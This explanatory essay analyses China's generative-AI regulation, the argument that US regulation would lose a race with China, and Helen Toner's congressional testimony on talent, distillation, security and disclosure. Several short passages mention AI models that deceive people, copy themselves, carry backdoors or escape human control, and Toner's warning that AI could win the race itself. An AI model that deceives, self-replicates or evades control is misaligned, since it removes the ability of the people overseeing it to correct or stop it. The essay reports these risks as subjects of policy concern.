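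Services also screen what users type and what the model writes, so developers don't have to build all the censorship into the model. This is probably one reason censorship has done less damage than the article expected. A filter that deletes an answer about Tiananmen doesn't affect the model's ability to write software or solve equations, which are the skills most comparisons with American models measure.

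The requirements for training data could do more harm. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter everything that remains. Alibaba asked in April 2024 for a more open attitude to training data, with more of the control applied to outputs. But these requirements are also the easiest to evade. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on where data comes from were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use forbidden data and hide it. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard.

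### Approvals and new rules since 2023

The CAC began approving services at the end of August 2023, and eleven companies had approval by 4 September. The total was 190 models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 it was 748 services, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications built on models already on file. New services averaged about 50 a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

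Approval is evidently not a bottleneck for the industry as a whole. The number of approvals is weaker evidence about the best models, because the CAC publishes only successes, and outsiders cannot tell how many applicants are stuck or how long the successful ones waited. Bit Wise expected the process to push some companies to focus on business customers or launch abroad first. Either response would hurt Chinese consumers more than Chinese research.

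Chinese authorities have kept adding rules. Besides the labelling rules and the standard on chatbots, they finalised a standard on training data in April 2025. When CSET published a translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, it could not find a public copy of the final version. In late 2025 the CAC was planning measures on chatbots that imitate human companions, according to *China TMT* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird.

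China still has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on one in its plans for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In November Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the same commitment and noted that no unified national law existed yet. Chinese regulators have so far preferred narrow rules that they can write and revise quickly.

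### Is this caution?

China's approach is cautious about speech but much less so about dangerous capabilities. People who call it cautious usually have its long list of obligations in mind, but the standard's list of 31 risks does not name help with biological weapons, hacking or a model that escapes human control. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination categories, and only 20 for each of the other 14. A technical document of February 2024 had told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons. The draft standard that followed in May dropped that passage.

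Besides political control, the standard covers the protection of children, personal data and intellectual property, and it directs developers to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Still, the scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety of content in services open to the public. Under these rules a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing it, so the Measures offer little reassurance about what a very capable model could do in a laboratory.

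The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the final text as encouraging innovation while keeping the Party in control of information. That is more accurate than calling Beijing cautious, because it is strict about what the public can read but fairly relaxed about how developers get their results.

### The dilemma for the race argument

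The article's point about regulation weakens the race argument against US regulation whether or not heavy rules slow Chinese firms. If they do, the United States can adopt some rules of its own without falling behind. If Chinese firms have nearly caught up despite heavy rules, then rules need not stop progress.

Both halves of the argument assume that the rules are heavy, and for training they mostly aren't. A defender of the race argument can say that China regulated speech, left research alone and narrowed the gap to months, as one would expect if light regulation of research helps. The first half also offers little security, because a government that can ease its rules when they start to hurt has not given its rival a lasting advantage. Beijing softened its draft in three months, and in August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make filing cheaper for companies.

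The second half has further problems. Chinese firms might have caught up sooner without the rules, and they could make up lost time by copying, which a leader can't do. The costs also differ in kind, so success under the Chinese rules is weak evidence about the effect of the American safety bills. Chinese developers pay for censors, keyword lists and filtered data, while the American bills would require developers to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, published safety policies and reports to the government.

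The effect of regulation is also hard to isolate. Ngor Luong of CSET, testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, considered Chinese AI governance alongside other influences on the country's AI growth, including American limits on investment. She began her recommendations with the need for accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power. Nobody has yet produced an assessment that separates the effect of China's AI rules from the effects of chips and money.

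Part of the argument about regulation still holds. Chinese officials test public chatbots before launch and can keep them offline, yet Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. A government check before public release can therefore coexist with fast progress, at least in a country that is not in the lead. This is directly relevant to American proposals for testing before release, but less so to proposals to limit training.

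### What American rules might cost

Adam Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, argued against regulation before a House subcommittee in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*. He said American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, and that most of the problem lay in the states. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. He blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weak technology sector, and wanted Congress to suspend new state rules on AI so that American firms could stay ahead of China.

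Thierer's worry about small firms is reasonable, but he did not estimate how much any rule would slow frontier developers, and most bills never become law. Europe's technology sector differs from America's in more ways than regulation. His remedy is partly compatible with what Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted, because a single federal law could replace conflicting state ones. He did not discuss China's own rules.

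Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety regulation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic risks. He guessed from the budgets of two nonprofit testing groups that a big company would spend about $25 million on such tests. Training a future GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

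Alexander compared this with an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which 2% higher costs would reduce to about 9.8 to one. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If multiplying the compute advantage by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead, 2% higher costs would shorten the lead by between three and six days.

One of the inputs to this figure looks too generous, since the gap between the best models is now only months. Alexander considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might accumulate. If both were true, the cost of training would double, which by the same conversion equals about four to seven months, or most of the American lead on several measures. A few rules like SB 53 would have a much smaller effect. He also thinks that selling China advanced chips would reduce the American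 advantage far more than any safety rule now under discussion.

Alexander is closer to Thierer on rules for companies that use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would make schools, hospitals and employers assess their systems for discrimination every year and let people appeal against decisions. These duties would fall on thousands of small organisations, some of which might give up on AI. A lead in computing power does not help them. Alexander expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to use, so he considers these rules a greater risk to the American position than safety tests for a few very large developers.

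## What Toner has told Congress about talent, security and the race

At four hearings between 2019 and 2026, Toner told Congress or its advisers how she thought the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. In 2019 she mostly wanted the country to welcome foreign researchers. By 2026 she also wanted AI companies to guard their secrets better and disclose more about the risks of their models. Since 2023 she has argued that competition with China is no reason to avoid regulation, but she has come to rate Chinese developers more highly.

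### 2019: open research and open borders

In June 2019, when CSET was five months old, Toner testified alongside Ding, her later co-author, at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing published as *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). She described AI as a general purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. She argued that military uses are a large part of the value of rocketry or nuclear energy but a small part of the value of AI, so controls modelled on those for missiles would mostly affect harmless work. Her example was Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, which had just awarded 23 grants to Chinese institutions. The first five listed covered subjects such as rehabilitation, machine translation and identifying objects in video.

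She expected broad restrictions on research to backfire. They would slow American labs, which build on work published openly around the world, and push researchers to move to Canada or Britain, or back to China.

Toner did accept some controls. She borrowed a test from Samm Sacks of New America, under which a technology deserves tighter control if it is essential to military technology, few people outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it, and the United States is truly ahead. Toner said most AI research met none of these conditions. In May 2025, at the House Judiciary Committee hearing published as *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), she called the export controls on chips a "huge success", or at least said they showed signs of being one. This largely fits her earlier position, because advanced chips come much closer to meeting Sacks's conditions than published research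 does.

Her 2019 view of data has held up less well. She thought calling data "the new oil" was an exaggeration, because a system needs data about the particular problem it is meant to solve. Chinese shopping records, for example, mainly help companies sell to Chinese shoppers. But an LLM learns from text on almost every subject, so one large collection of text serves many purposes. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the volume of high-quality data was "a major factor" in how advanced a model becomes. Her narrower point, that lax privacy rules would not give China a general advantage, holds up better, since much of the text used to train LLMs comes from the internet rather than consumer records.

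Her main recommendation was to offer more visas and green cards to AI workers. Of the computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States, 59% came from abroad. More than 85% of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computing and engineering intended to stay after graduating, and nearly as many stayed. She warned that keeping out top Chinese researchers would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government". In a CSET paper on China's approach to technical talent, Zwetsloot reported that Chinese officials consider America's hold on Chinese researchers a serious obstacle to their ambitions.

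### Do Chinese researchers stay?

CSET's own studies support Toner's figures for people with doctorates. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham used answers about future plans from an annual census of everyone who earns a doctorate at an American university. They found little evidence that the United States was becoming less attractive to Chinese students.

Because plans can change, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) looked at where graduates actually lived, using a 2017 government survey that sampled 124,580 people with American doctorates. An estimated 77% of the roughly 178,000 foreign citizens who had earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or maths between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States. The rate was 90% for Chinese citizens, 87% for Indians and 66% for other foreign citizens. In computing and maths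 it was 76% across all nationalities.

A 2019 edition of the survey was available, but graduates living abroad had been less likely to answer it, which could have inflated the stay rate. The figures therefore come from an earlier edition and predate most of the recent tension between the United States and China. CSET's research on AI, which covers the years through 2018, also predates most of that tension. It found that about nine in ten Chinese citizens with American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years.

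International graduates with PhDs are also the most likely to stay in the United States. O'Brien (2024) found that only 41% of all international graduates of American universities stay long term. About three-quarters of those with PhDs do, compared with half of those with master's degrees and fewer than one in five of those with bachelor's degrees. The PhD figures are the right ones for elite research but a poor guide to the wider supply of engineers who apply AI.

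The best recent evidence comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, which used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the share who stayed is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, but there was clearly no mass departure.

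Even so, a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Two others took senior AI roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

Stay rates also leave out researchers who never came to the United States. Of the researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China as undergraduates, 56% were at American institutions. If that share fell to 40% and nine in ten of those who came still stayed, the United States would keep 360 of every 1,000 such researchers instead of 504, with no change in the stay rate. Something like this may be happening. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese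 researchers are choosing to stay at home, although they had limited data on this.

Toner was therefore right that Chinese researchers who come to the United States tend to stay, but that is less reassuring than it was in 2019. She also ranks American strengths differently now. In 2025 she told the House Judiciary Committee that access to compute was the country's biggest advantage and that talent was one of the biggest.

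### 2024: China as an excuse

In a written statement to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024, Toner (2024) said that people often treated the fear of losing to China as a "knock-down argument" against rules of any kind, but that this argument was "not nearly as strong as it seems". She cited the 2023 article and gave much the same reasons.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic chairman, asked her to expand on this. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, records her answer that competition with China deserved close attention but had become "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She added that regulation could help the industry. Surveys had found that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so rules that made AI more trustworthy might increase sales and pay for more research. This argument is plausible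 but thinly supported. The surveys suggest that people distrust AI, but they don't show that regulation would reassure them, and use of AI has since grown quickly without much regulation.

She was more convincing when she distinguished between kinds of rules. In 2025 she conceded that requiring every developer to follow a fixed checklist of a dozen steps could hurt American companies. A duty to disclose information would not force them to build their systems in any particular way. Her 2024 proposals were mostly of this lighter kind: transparency requirements, research on measuring AI, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and clearer liability for harm.

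She also drew on her time on OpenAI's board, which she had left ten months earlier. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the joint board's approval. Toner saw this as an example of commercial pressure overriding a company's own safeguards. This is a reason for outside rules that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

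Toner's account of China's AI industry has changed more than her conclusion. In 2024 she said China was "scrambling to keep up". In May 2025 she called its AI sector "certainly competitive" with America's, though not about to "run far away". By 2026 she was explaining to senators how Chinese companies stayed so close behind.

### What distillation explains

Many people in Washington attributed DeepSeek's progress to theft. At the 2025 House hearing, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it "straight-up stealing". Toner asked to respond, and said that from what was publicly known, DeepSeek had probably used distillation as one small part of its work, as many American developers do, and its researchers "were genuinely innovating".

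In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Google researchers developed an early version in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Google now uses the technique to make its smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash models. The dispute is over companies distilling a rival's model to build a competing product, which the American companies' terms of service forbid.

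The most detailed public evidence that Toner cited in 2026 came from Anthropic. The company reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation. If we assume, for illustration, that each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than 1% of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data. The effect could still be large, because the final stages of training use much less data and its quality matters more. Anthropic's count also includes only the activity it detected on its own service.

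Toner concluded that distillation clearly helped but was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow so fast. She called Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy as if their progress rested on theft alone. In 2023 she, Xiao and Ding had emphasised Chinese imitation of foreign work. Chinese labs had improved a good deal by 2026, but the two descriptions also support different arguments. Dependence on foreign work was a reason not to fear that China would surge ahead, while the originality Toner described in 2026 was a reason to doubt that stopping theft would hold it back.

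The US government has since taken a harder line. On 8 September 2026, three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's November 2026 article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

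Toner's judgment is closer to theirs, but she based it on public information, and the agencies may know more. She had asked that the FBI and the intelligence agencies find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation and whether the Chinese government was helping. Until some of that evidence is public, her caution about the size of the effect seems right.

### Other leaks, and the people who might cause them

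Toner's larger worry was that a campaign against distillation would draw attention away from worse losses. Distillation cannot copy a whole model. A thief who wants the whole model needs its file of parameters, which probably takes up several terabytes for a leading model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a Chinese citizen of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips, while he worked at Google. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the 2024 Senate hearing that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have stolen GPT-4.

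She therefore recommended measures that would help against several threats at once. She wanted the government to share more intelligence with AI companies, and the Justice Department to make clear that companies may warn each other about attacks without breaking antitrust law. She also wanted Congress to consider making it easier for companies to vet and monitor staff who handle the most sensitive secrets.

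This last proposal is hard to reconcile with welcoming foreign researchers. Darrell Issa, who chaired the House hearing, argued that Beijing could pressure Chinese researchers through their families. Toner agreed, but only for "a small fraction" of them. She asked for a "scalpel" that would pick out risky individuals, not a "sledgehammer" of measures against immigrants. Even targeted vetting may affect many innocent people. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. If vetting drove away even a modest number of them, it could do the United States more harm than good.

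### What to disclose and what to keep secret

Issa also saw a conflict between security and transparency, warning that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets would give foreign adversaries an advantage. Toner replied that the government had a national security interest in both, and that the information the public most needs is largely different from what a rival would most like to steal. In her 2026 testimony, she sorted this information roughly as follows.

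| Information | Toner's position |
|---|---|
| Results of tests for capabilities and risks | Disclose, with the most sensitive results going only to the government |
| The goals and rules a model is trained to follow | Disclose |
| The company's reasons for thinking its safety measures are sufficient | Disclose, at least in outline |
| How far the company uses AI to automate its own research | Disclose |
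| Employees' concerns about public safety | Protect the employees who report them |
| Model parameters | Keep secret |
| Details of model design and training methods | Keep secret |
| Full training datasets | Keep secret |
| Chip designs | Keep secret |

Where the two interests do overlap, she would limit who receives the information. A company could give the results of tests on hacking or biological weapons only to the government. For other sensitive material, auditors could work in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, so no copy would have to leave the building. She also pointed out that spies can already target the information where the companies keep it, so what matters is how much extra risk disclosure adds.

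This answer works well for most of the table, but progress in automating research is a difficult case. Rivals would learn where to look from a report that a certain approach had greatly sped up a company's work, even if the report left out the method. Toner also has the most reason to want this information, because she fears that AI which improves AI could set off a runaway process, and she does not want that to happen in secret. Reporting to the government first would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

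In 2024, training data was the first item on Toner's list of things developers should be open about. When Representative Jamie Raskin read a similar list back to her in 2025, she said she would "not necessarily advocate" including it. The change fits her growing concern with trade secrets, but without access to the data, outsiders would find it harder to detect problems in it. At the 2024 hearing, senators and witnesses discussed one such problem, a Stanford finding that data used to train image generators contained child sexual abuse material.

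Her requests also became more modest in other ways. In 2025 she told the House that cooperation between companies and the government on testing and intelligence should most likely stay voluntary, though she supported using legal powers to compel disclosure if necessary. Her 2026 recommendations included a whistleblower bill sponsored by Senator Chuck Grassley but not the liability rules she had sought in 2024. The later hearings were about trade secrets, which may partly explain the difference.

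### Who wins the race

According to CSET (2026), Toner told Hawley at the April 2026 hearing that, as things stood, the winner of any AI race between the two countries "is the AI". She still thought it "very important" for the American AI sector to stay ahead of China's, but said the United States would gain nothing if doing so meant AI overran the planet.

This goes further than the 2023 article, which argued that regulation was unlikely to end the United States' lead. If a lead is worthless without control of the technology, some rules are worth having even if they shrink that lead. Toner did not quantify how much of the lead she would give up. Supporters of the race argument can reply that American caution achieves little if a Chinese lab builds an uncontrollable system a few months later. Disclosure rules for American companies would not prevent that, though the cooperation with Beijing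 that Trump has rejected might.
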